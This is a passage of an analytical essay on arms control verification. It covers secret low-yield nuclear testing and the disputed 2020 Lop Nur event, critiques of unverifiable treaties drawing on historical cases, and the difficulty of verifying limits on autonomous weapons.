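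Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences examined how much a state could gain by testing in secret. In 2002, its panel judged that no state could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons. The 2012 report found that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety checks and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help a state improve or validate more advanced designs.

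These findings only partly support Harold Brown's claim that a cheating state faces a "double bind", because a 300-tonne test could be useful and still escape identification. Such a test would be most useful to a country with little data from earlier tests, so it would help China more than America.

### Which explanation fits?

Good detection explains why no state seems to have tried a large secret test, but not why so few states test openly, since a government that announces a test has no need to hide it. North Korea's six tests show that detection alone does not prevent testing. Detection matters because it means a state that wants the benefits of a large test must also accept the political consequences.

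The nuclear powers also need tests less than they once did. Since 1992 the United States has carried out 34 subcritical experiments, and it uses supercomputers, lasers and X-ray machines to study how warheads age. SWP estimates that the whole programme costs $10 billion to $16 billion a year. It argues that an underground test mainly shows that a weapon works, while the newer methods help scientists understand why. Advocates of testing reply that the computer models still depend on data from the Cold War and that the plutonium in the warheads is ageing.

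Simulation fits American restraint very well but explains China's less well. China had carried out far fewer tests when it stopped, with poorer instruments.

| Country | Tests before it stopped | Last acknowledged test | Stated position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 1992 | Threatens to test "on an equal basis" with others |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 715 | 1990 | Will test only if the United States does |
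| China | 45, by SWP's count | 1996 | Says that it keeps its moratorium |

CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* gives 64 Chinese tests rather than 45, but either figure is far below those of the other two countries. Because of this gap, a return to testing would hurt the United States more than it would help. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts*, a Defense News article, that specialists expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the opportunity to catch up.

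If China and Russia would gain from renewed testing more than their rivals, fear of helping those rivals cannot be the main reason they hold back. They may prefer to let the United States test first and take the blame, and then follow. But that blame matters only if other governments would treat an open test as disgraceful.

Several things suggest that other states would condemn a nuclear test. In 2016 the Security Council reaffirmed the norm against testing, and its five permanent members declared that any test would defeat the purpose of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) lists this statement and others. By late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty. India and Pakistan have not signed, yet neither has tested since 1998. China claims credit for its restraint, as in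 *Holding the line* (2026), a China Daily opinion piece marking 30 years of the country's moratorium. It would be unlikely to do so if it wanted testing to carry no stigma.

"Taboo", the Arms Control Association's word for this, is too strong, because American officials in Trump's first term discussed a test as a way to push China into arms talks. The Heritage Foundation called for immediate testing in its Project 2025 report. In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, argued for tests to find out whether modern electronics would survive a nuclear attack, according to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026). He made the argument at a public conference without apparent embarrassment. His worry about electronics may be justified, but underground tests only partly reproduce an open-air explosion, and the 1963 treaty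 bans tests in the air and in space.

These explanations account for the halt better together than separately. Simulation and a large store of data reduce what the United States would gain from a test. Stigma makes testing politically damaging for all the major powers, and good detection prevents them from avoiding that damage by testing large weapons secretly. These factors do little to prevent very small tests, where a country like China may have more to gain and a better chance of avoiding detection.

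### Russia withdraws its ratification

The CTBT can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States.

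The withdrawal had limited practical effect. Russia completed its part of the monitoring network the following month, and its 32 facilities still send data to Vienna. It remains a signatory, so it still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Kremlin also promised not to test as long as Washington did not, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. This promise is explicitly conditional, much like many states' commitments on gas under the Geneva Protocol.

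### Trump's order and the charge against China

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, which he accused of testing. The announcement caused confusion, which Lewis and Stein (2025) discuss in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. The department does not test nuclear weapons, and some people thought the order meant testing missiles rather than setting off nuclear explosions. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, soon played down the order.

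The State Department had expressed concern about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, but it made its most detailed charge on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide it, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes (Michigan Public, 2026). *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, calls these the most far-reaching American accusations against China since both countries signed the test-ban treaty.

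Floyd said the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, but that they were far below the level at which it could identify a nuclear explosion and it could not establish their cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, although a reader of the first might easily have thought that it cleared China.

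Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, then argued that the event was almost certainly a single explosion. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Lop Nur test site, had recorded it at magnitude 2.75. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR agrees that the mix of seismic waves fits an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thinks the event could still have been natural. A map in Dengler (2026), in *Not My Fault*, shows that small natural earthquakes do occur in the area.

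SWP finds the charge more convincing. It suggests that the second tremor came from a cavity collapsing after a muffled explosion. The State Department estimates a yield of 10 tonnes if the explosion was not muffled. SWP multiplies this by 20 to 40 to account for muffling, and considers the resulting 200 to 400 tonnes too much for a lawful experiment. This reasoning is partly circular, because the yield is suspicious only if China muffled the explosion, which is part of what has to be proved. The CTBTO's coordinates place the two tremors nearly 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a collapsing cavity, although locations based on such weak signals may be badly wrong.

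China calls the accusation groundless and says Washington wants an excuse to resume testing. Russia also denies testing, and its envoy in Vienna dismissed the charge against China as baseless, according to RIA Novosti's *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026). These denials do not settle the matter, because China has a plausible motive and has not explained the event convincingly, and the United States may have secret evidence it does not want to reveal. On the public evidence, a Chinese test is possible, but no independent body has confirmed one.

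### Could doubts about small tests bring back large ones?

The clearest danger is that governments' promises not to test are conditional. The American moratorium allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests, and Russia promises to respond if the United States resumes. An unexplained tremor could therefore give the United States a legal argument for an open test, which would release Russia from its promise. Floyd warns in an Associated Press report that such a spiral might never stop.

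The compliance condition suggests that suspicion could weaken restraint on large tests. With the values used earlier, an open test, which everyone will detect, is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 18.3. For a tiny test with a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the threshold is 1.2. If a government becomes convinced that its rivals already test in secret, it has no agreement left to lose, and its threshold for an open test falls to 9.3. If other states also partly accept those suspicions as an excuse, and the disgrace is halved, the threshold falls further, to 4.8.

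It is reassuring that suspicions about other countries have not so far led the United States to resume explosive testing. American officials suspected a Russian test in 1999 and have questioned since 2019 whether Russia and China are refraining from tests, yet the Biden administration reaffirmed the moratorium. According to Kimball, the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test by September 2026, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The United States would need six to ten months to prepare a basic test and two to three years to prepare one with full instruments, so other governments would probably have some warning.

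Suspicion about tiny tests has not been enough alone to bring back large ones. Such suspicion is more dangerous now because other limits on nuclear weapons have lapsed and the American president is openly willing to use it as a reason to test. It could equally have been used to argue for inspections, but the United States has not ratified the treaty that would allow them.

Some checks would be possible without the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. The Biden administration also invited the other four recognised nuclear powers to send observers to Nevada, but Russia and China declined. Such visits could show that a particular experiment was lawful, but they could not rule out other activity at the site. The United States is also trying to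 improve its own ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, and set off chemical explosives underground for this purpose on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times.

At the end of 2026 the moratorium is still holding, at least for large tests. In July Tonga signed and ratified the treaty, bringing the number of ratifications to 179, but none of the nine missing countries seems close to joining. Iran claims that the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities could delay the treaty further, according to ABNA's *Diamnya institusi antarabangsa tentang pencerobohan terhadap Iran mempersoalkan kredibiliti mereka* (2026). Floyd wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. All three leaders travelled to Shenzhen in November with nuclear arms control on the agenda, according to Gândul's *Mesaj de forță înaintea summitului trilateral din Shenzhen*. That month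 Russia's envoy in Vienna said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

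## Can a treaty that cannot be fully checked do harm?

Some critics of arms control think that an unverifiable treaty can be worse than no treaty, because an honest state gives up a weapon and lowers its guard while its enemy secretly does neither. Much recent criticism of this kind comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that favours stronger US nuclear forces. Dodge (2026) makes the case at greatest length in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* and concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms-control treaties, at least as it has practised arms control so far.

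### Do honest states comply while others cheat?

A democracy finds it hard to break a treaty in secret, because legislators, officials and journalists may expose it. A dictatorship faces fewer such obstacles, so a treaty between the two may restrain only the democracy. Dodge adds that elected leaders who have praised a treaty are slow to admit that it is failing, since voters might blame them.

In her most striking example, Germany declared in the 1930s that its new battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons. It actually displaced 41,700 tons, 19 per cent more. Thomas Phillips, a British naval planner who had helped negotiate the naval agreement with Germany, said that the main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty at first rejected higher estimates from its own intelligence service. By Dodge's account, it fully accepted its mistake only when the Soviet navy shared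 an estimate, 17 months after British forces had sunk the ship.

She finds the same reluctance in Washington. In 2014, after at least a year of private meetings, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It took two more years to convene the treaty's commission on disputes. By the time it left the treaty in 2019, Russia had expanded the banned work. Before the Senate approved New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, the State Department said the United States could answer Russian cheating by loading more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Russia later blocked inspections and suspended the treaty. The United States withheld some data in return but added no warheads.

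*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), the institute's earlier study, examined four cases of cheating using the same 12 questions: Germany after 1919, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. It found that authoritarian governments were more prone to cheat, but suggested that the difference in stakes may matter most, because in three of the four cases the violator cared far more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it.

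The division between honest democracies and cheating dictatorships is less clear than Dodge implies. Germany was a democracy when it began to evade the Treaty of Versailles. Koch and colleagues say it did so because the victors had forced the treaty on it. The United States accepted rules in 1930 against sinking merchant ships without warning, but ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

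Better evidence comes from the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reports that he found democracies somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy broke the rules, which supports the critics. But one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". His study covers conduct in war, which an enemy can usually see. A state cannot respond to a secret programme it does not know about, so one-sided restraint could last much longer in peacetime.

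The 2018 study's sample also limits what the study can prove. Koch and colleagues chose only cases of cheating. They concede that this may look skewed, but reply that few agreements have never been violated. Whether anyone has ever violated it is a harsh test for a treaty with 190 members, since a single cheat would count as failure. Two of the four cases also concern terms that victors imposed on a defeated country, which are a poor guide to treaties that states join freely.

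Most of these violations were also fairly easy to detect. Allied inspectors had almost unlimited access to Germany in the early years of the Versailles Treaty. The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker wrote that the inspection system did not fail, but that nobody enforced it after 1925. Dodge agrees and argues that better verification cannot make up for a lack of political will. If she is right, her argument counts against well-verified treaties as much as poorly verified ones, so it gives no special reason to reject a ban that inspectors cannot check.

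### Can enemies agree on anything worth having?

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) bases its case on a paradox from the strategist Colin Gray. Friendly states such as Britain and the United States do not need arms control, while hostile states need it but cannot agree on anything that matters. Trachtenberg thinks this describes the present, because the United States wants to preserve the international order while Russia and China want to replace it and are building up their forces to do so. He would keep talking to both governments but does not expect a treaty to result.

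The paradox is a useful warning against treating a signature as a sign of friendship, but its assumption that states with opposed goals have no interests in common goes too far. Britain and Germany tried to destroy each other in the Second World War, yet each preferred a war without gas to a war with it. Even Koch and colleagues, who quote the paradox, say that the 1987 missile treaty was certainly in the American interest when Washington signed it. Enemies can share an interest in avoiding a particular danger or expense, though changing circumstances may end that shared interest.

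### What follows detection?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought the debate of his day paid too much attention to catching cheats. In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gains from cheating. He put the argument to a wider audience in *After Detection* (1961), where he wrote that a government planning to cheat will think about how to avoid the penalty as well as detection.

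*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) describes how Iklé ranked the possible penalties. He expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget violations. He thought economic and political sanctions might worry a cautious violator but not an adventurous one, and that the injured state might not want to endanger its other policies to punish a breach it could no longer undo.

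Iklé divided military responses to a violation into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured state to the position it would have held without the treaty. He thought these were a weak deterrent, since a state that cheated would gain if it went undetected and be no worse off if it was caught. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than before, for example through an arms build-up. They require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", because the injured state must pay for the weapons and accept the risk of a fiercer arms race.

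In the compliance condition, Iklé's objection to restorative measures holds when L, the loss from the agreement's collapse, is zero. A restorative response punishes a state that benefits from the agreement, because that state loses something when the arms race resumes, but it does not punish one that signed only to gain time or restrain its rival. To deter the second kind of state, others have to add a penalty. Iklé was right that detection without a response is not enough, but a threatened response does little if detection is unlikely. Suppose a punitive build-up would impose a penalty of 1 a year on the violator for five years, starting the year after the breach. With δ = 0.9, that penalty is equivalent to about 3.7 today. The threat therefore deters any breach that gains the violator less than 3.7 if others are certain to notice it, but only those that gain less than 0.37 if the chance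 of detection is one in ten.

Roberts found that governments had many more ways to respond to violations in 2001 than in 1961, including treaty organisations, better-targeted sanctions and the UN Security Council, but he found few violators that had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Some violations also leave no sensible way to restore the balance. The United States would not rebuild its biological arsenal to punish Russia, for example, but it could improve its defences against disease.

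Krasnoyarsk is the only one of the four cases in the 2018 study that ended peacefully with the violation resolved. The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and formally called it a breach in 1985. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. Koch and colleagues credit six years of steady American pressure, along with Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. Dodge gives nearly all the credit to political change in Moscow. We cannot tell from this episode which mattered more, but pressure alone had achieved little under Gorbachev's predecessors.

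The record supports Iklé's pessimism about forcing a determined government to comply. Koch and colleagues therefore recommend that governments identify the likely violations and decide how to respond before they sign.

### Does a treaty lull its members?

In *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control* (1963), a RAND study for the US Air Force, the economist Harvey Averch described a danger that inspectors could not remove. He assumed that the United States was ahead, that the Soviet Union knew more about American forces than the United States knew about Soviet ones, and that some Soviet weapons would soon be obsolete. The Soviet Union could then offer to limit the obsolete weapons, admit inspectors and keep every promise, while it developed better weapons. But it might make exactly the same offer if it wanted a stable balance. Americans would therefore learn nothing about Soviet intentions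 from the agreement, but it might still make them less suspicious.

Averch was careful to add that he had not shown such agreements to be bad on balance. A simple comparison shows what that would take. Let q₀ be the chance that an enemy has a weapon when there is no treaty, and q₁ the chance that it has the weapon secretly under a treaty. Let a be the damage it could do to a prepared state, and b the damage to a state that has neglected its defences. Leaving aside the money saved and the value of any weapon the honest state gives up, the treaty does harm when

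b/a > q₀/q₁

If a treaty cuts the chance from 60 to 20 per cent, it does harm only if neglect more than triples the damage. If it cuts the chance only to 50 per cent, it does harm once neglect raises the damage by more than 20 per cent. A state that keeps up its defences (so that b equals a) benefits from any reduction in the chance. Neglect is therefore most likely to make a treaty harmful when the treaty reduces the chance only slightly.

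Critics most often cite the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. Trachtenberg says American officials hoped these limits would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but the greatest build-up of powerful Soviet missiles came after the treaty. Dodge adds that American work on missile defence shrank while Soviet work continued.

The sequence does not prove that the treaty caused the build-up, which might have been as large or larger without it. SALT I's limits on launchers also let the Soviet Union lawfully put more warheads on each missile, which better monitoring would not have prevented. The evidence on defences is more awkward for the treaty's supporters. The United States built the one site that the treaty still allowed, then shut it in 1976, only months after it became fully operational. That may show complacency, or that the system was not worth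 its cost.

The usual reply to the lulling argument is that a state can keep up its defences under a treaty. That reply doesn't work for the ABM Treaty, which restricted the defences themselves, but it works much better for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which allows vaccines, detectors and protective research. When the United States fought Iraq in 1991, 16 years after the convention took effect, it vaccinated many of its troops against anthrax. The 1987 missile treaty also left room to prepare, because it did not ban early research and design. This allowed the United States to test a missile of the formerly banned range in August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended.

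Dodge also blames the interwar treaties for Western unreadiness in 1939. But she quotes the American columnist Walter Lippmann, who listed the German moves that did not lead the United States to arm: the remilitarisation of the Rhineland, the conquest of Austria and the break-up of Czechoslovakia. Germany made these moves openly, so Americans who saw them and did nothing were not relying on a treaty to keep them safe. The Depression and the wish to stay out of another European war better explain their inaction.

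### Do unclear violations poison relations?

An unverifiable ban can cause quarrels. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised the SALT negotiators, complained that the debate over Soviet violations had turned into legal quibbling and distracted Americans from the state of their own forces. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that key terms in SALT were vague because this suited weapons Moscow was developing.

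Roberts describes how such disputes split Washington into two camps. One saw every allegation as proof that arms control was a delusion, while the other ignored allegations because it suspected the accusers of wanting to destroy the treaties. The disputes also damaged American credibility abroad. Many allies doubted the American evidence after the "yellow rain" charges, and again in 1998 after the United States bombed a Sudanese factory that it linked to chemical weapons. Roberts notes that doubt could also be convenient, since arguing about the evidence was easier than helping to impose penalties.

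But a ban can also make evidence clearer. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland, so its position was a breach whatever its purpose. Without the treaty, it would have been just another military installation. Roberts also thinks global treaties were essential in persuading governments to impose harsh terms on Iraq after the 1991 war. A state that objects to a neighbour's weapons is pursuing its own interest, but if the weapons are illegal, it can ask others to help enforce a rule they have all accepted.

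The record supports this reply when the treaty bans something visible or the accused state has already lost most of its international support. It supports the reply more weakly when a ban depends on the purpose of an activity, as the BWC does, and a dishonest government can use such a ban to make false charges sound more serious.

### Would a better treaty have been available?

A weak treaty may satisfy the public and remove the pressure for a stronger one. The partial test ban of 1963 probably did this to some extent by moving testing underground. A government can also cite its membership in a weak treaty as evidence of good conduct, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

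The charge is hard to prove because it assumes a stronger treaty was within reach. The Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspectors, so the realistic alternative to the BWC was probably no ban on possession. The BWC also obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and in 1993, 21 years after signing it, states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the inspections the BWC lacks. The BWC's existence also does not explain why the attempt to add inspections to it failed in 2001, since the United States objected to the inspections themselves.

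Almost any treaty looks harmful next to a perfect version of itself, so the fairer comparison is with no treaty. By that standard, the United States gave up very little under the BWC, since Nixon had already renounced biological weapons. Even Koch and colleagues, who expect states to violate any such agreement, accept that the BWC may be valuable for setting international norms. The result is much less certain for the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses that the United States might have wanted. Dodge thinks that arms control probably prolonged the Cold War by steering competition away from areas of American strength, while supporters have claimed that it helped to end the Cold War. Neither side can show what would have happened without it.

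### What a wider comparison finds

It is easy to pick individual cases that suit an argument. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) try to avoid this in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, by looking at attempts to control weapons from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They build on reviews by two legal scholars. Sean Watts identified six features that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Rebecca Crootof listed eight that affect whether a ban succeeds. Both reviews suggest that the weapon's effectiveness matters most.

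Scharre and Lamberth sort the features into two groups, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want to limit a weapon, given its military value and how horrible they think it is. Feasibility is whether they can make a limit work. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as a success if it restrains what states do, even if some states violate it or it lasts only for a time.

| Factor | What Scharre and Lamberth find | Cases they cite |
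|---|---|---|
| Military value | States seldom give up a weapon that offers a decisive or unique advantage | Nuclear weapons, which no campaign has abolished |
| Horror | States are readier to ban weapons that seem cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising | Blinding lasers; bullets that leave glass in the body |
| Clarity of the line | Total bans usually last better than rules that permit some uses | Gas, compared with submarines and bombing |
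| Number of parties | Fewer parties can manage more complicated rules | American and Soviet missile treaties |
| Ability to verify | States need some way to see what others do, but not always inspectors | Satellites under SALT I; warships under the 1922 naval treaty |

Lamberth and Scharre also find that an agreement's legal status has almost no effect on its success. They argue that fear of retaliation in kind restrains states in wartime, and that fear of disgrace has little effect. This claim is too sweeping, because many weak enemies were spared gas attacks, and in their 2023 article they themselves call the nuclear taboo a rare exception.

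The comparison helps suggest what to look for, but it is weaker as a test. Because it covers only attempts at control, it cannot show how often states leave a weapon unused when nobody has tried to ban it. It also counts restraint after a treaty as success even if the treaty did not cause it, which creates a selection problem because states may agree to ban weapons they would have given up anyway. The judgments of each weapon's military value were made with the outcome already known, which makes it easy to infer that a weapon was valuable because states kept using it.

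Scharre and Lamberth also give exceptions their own explanations. They say that clear, simple bans do better, but the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have complicated definitions, and the missile treaties were complicated throughout. They explain the landmine and cluster munitions treaties by the appeal of a ban that looks total, and the missile treaties by the small number of parties. Each explanation is plausible, but with so many factors, a reader could explain almost any result. The cases also aren't independent, since Scharre and Lamberth think the ban on landmines helped to produce the ban on cluster munitions.

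Whether a ban has succeeded also depends on which states' behaviour counts. Scharre and Lamberth describe the landmine and cluster-munition bans as largely successful, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. They quote Crootof's warning that a ban can hardly count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine.

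### Four weakly verified limits

Four further cases help to separate the influence of verification from that of the other factors.

| Agreement | Checks | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules (1930 and 1936): save the crew before sinking a merchant ship | None, but survivors and wreckage revealed breaches | Collapsed early in the Second World War |
| Nuclear withdrawals (1991–92): parallel American and Soviet, then Russian, pledges on short-range weapons | None | Both sides withdrew thousands of warheads; Washington later said Russia had not kept every pledge |
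| Outer Space Treaty (1967): no nuclear weapons in orbit, no bases on the Moon | Visits to sites on the Moon; states' own tracking of objects in orbit | No known breach of the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Landmine ban (1997) and cluster-munition ban (2008) | Members report on their own stocks; no routine inspections | Large-scale destruction of stocks; six withdrawals in 2025 and early 2026 |

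The submarine rules failed although everyone could see the violations. Lamberth and Scharre explain that Germany tried to follow similar rules early in the First World War, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. It also had a small crew and little room for survivors. Following the rules meant risking the boat or letting the enemy's supplies through. Restraint on bombing cities was also fragile, because a navigator could break it by accident. In August 1940 German aircraft that had lost their way bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany then began the Blitz.

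The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 were almost the opposite case. Nobody could count the warheads, but both the American and Soviet governments wanted to get rid of them. President George H. W. Bush announced in September that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces, surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev responded within eight days. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments feared losing control of small, scattered warheads. They put speed ahead of verification because a negotiated treaty might have taken years.

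The lack of checks mattered more once relations worsened. American officials could not verify how many warheads Russia had kept, and by the 2000s they were complaining that it had not met all its commitments. In 2023 Russia announced that it had moved short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon it removed from them in 1991. The pledges worked well for getting rid of unwanted weapons but less well as a permanent limit.

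The Outer Space Treaty has lasted longer, largely because the weapons it bans had few advantages. A missile on the ground is cheaper and easier to control than a bomb in orbit, and the treaty does not ban missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. The banned weapons may now be more useful. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could destroy other satellites over a wide area. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Other states can track a satellite but may not be able to tell what is inside, so verification would matter much more if such a weapon became useful.

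The landmine ban comes closest to doing the harm that critics describe. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, while neighbouring Russia stayed outside the treaty and later used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left the treaty because they want mines for their own defence. Lithuania had already left the cluster-munition ban in March 2025. Ukraine has declared that it is suspending the landmine ban, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

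Secret cheating played no part in the five governments' decisions to leave the mine ban. Finland knew that Russia had never joined, so inspections would not have told it anything new. Finland also had time to reconsider, because a member at peace can leave after six months' notice. All five governments left openly, before anyone had attacked them. In those countries, the stigma against mines was evidently weaker than the fear of invasion. It still had some force elsewhere, since Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay.

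Across these cases, weakly verified limits lasted while states had little use for the weapon or had a lawful substitute. They broke when complying put soldiers or sailors in immediate danger, or when a powerful neighbour outside the agreement began to look threatening. A clear rule helped states recognise a breach but could not make them keep accepting the risks of complying. Poor verification did the most damage after relations had worsened, as with the 1991 pledges, because each side then had reason to suspect the other and no way to check.

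## Could stigma restrain autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may be a drone, a vehicle or a ship's gun, and it need not use AI. A few have existed for years in limited roles. One example in Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area looking for a target. Campaigners have tried since 2013 to stigmatize these weapons before they become common, but a ban would be harder to verify than most bans on older weapons.

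### A difference that lies in software

A drone may need its operator's approval for every target one day and select its own targets the next, with no visible change. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, explain that autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It comes in degrees and can vary by task. An inspector could examine the software, but the owner could install a different version after the inspection. The inspector would also learn how the weapon recognises its targets, which could help an enemy fool it. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their "dead zone" for this kind of reason.

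The main attempt to write a rule is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by a group of government experts, covers any weapon system that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. An inspector might be able to establish that a weapon has this ability. But the draft mostly restricts how armies use such weapons, so a dispute would usually be about what happened in a particular attack.

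Outsiders can seldom tell whether a weapon attacked without human control. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but it left unclear whether any had attacked people that way. Public information still often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a particular strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

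### What outsiders could still observe

An attack is usually visible and sometimes contains a clue about whether a human chose the target. If a drone keeps manoeuvring towards a moving target after jamming has cut its radio link, a human may no longer be choosing the target. But some drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, and others pursue a target that an operator picked before losing contact. Captured drones are better evidence, because engineers can study their computers.

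An army could deny a single autonomous attack more easily than a policy of making them. Suppose that each attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving proof, through a captured drone, a leaked video or a deserter. If those chances are independent, outsiders would have a 63 per cent chance of proving at least one violation after 1,000 attacks in a year. With the earlier values for the compliance condition, that would deter violations worth up to 11.7, compared with 1.2 for a 5 per cent chance of proof. The calculation assumes that there is an agreement to lose and that other governments would treat proof as disgraceful, but so far neither is true.

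Doctrine and procurement leave records before any attack. An army has to tell its officers who may approve a strike and train them accordingly, which is hard to do in complete secrecy. According to a SIPRI event note published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, governments carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact during procurement. These records show what a government planned, though soldiers under fire may do something else. The records are more likely to reach the public in a democracy, so a treaty that relied on them would expose democracies much more than other members.

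Logs could help investigators reconstruct a disputed attack. A weapon could record each target, the time and the person who approved it. Its owner could then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that does not reveal the log's contents but would let investigators check later whether anyone had altered them. Investigators still could not be sure that the original entries were true, or that an operator who pressed "approve" had exercised any judgement, since someone supervising 20 drones, each proposing a target every two minutes, would have an average of six seconds for each decision.

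Accident investigations can uncover that kind of problem. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A human made the final decision, but based it largely on the machine's mistake. The alliance between the two countries helped the inquiry.

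The draft rules leave nearly all these checks to the state that owns the weapon. The December 2025 text calls for "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents and encourages voluntary exchanges about legal reviews, but it does not provide for foreign inspectors. The experts adopted a weaker version on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The loss of traceability matters most for verification, because requiring it would have pushed armies to keep the records that investigators need.

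### The campaign since 2013

Academics were the first to warn about autonomous weapons. In 2009 some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, but governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began its public work in 2013. That year Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, argued that machines should not have the power to decide who lives or dies. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing the subject in 2014. By May 2020 the coalition had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and 30 CCW parties supported a ban.

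Rosert and Sauer compared this campaign with the successful ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Machines should not decide to kill |
| Visible harm | Permanent blindness, which people can easily imagine | Lost limbs, documented in field hospitals and photographs | No characteristic injury |
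| Legal basis | The ban on unnecessary suffering | The duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers | Human control, not yet an established rule |
| Method | Mostly quiet persuasion by Red Cross experts | Public campaign by more than 1,000 organisations | Public campaign and expert briefings |
| Result | Ban inside the CCW in 1995, before the weapons were in general use | Treaty outside the CCW in 1997 | No treaty |

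Campaigners against cluster munitions called them "de facto landmines", which linked them to a weapon that people already condemned. Autonomous weapons have no such obvious comparison. Stigma also usually depends on a sharp line between the condemned weapon and others, which is hard to draw for autonomous weapons.

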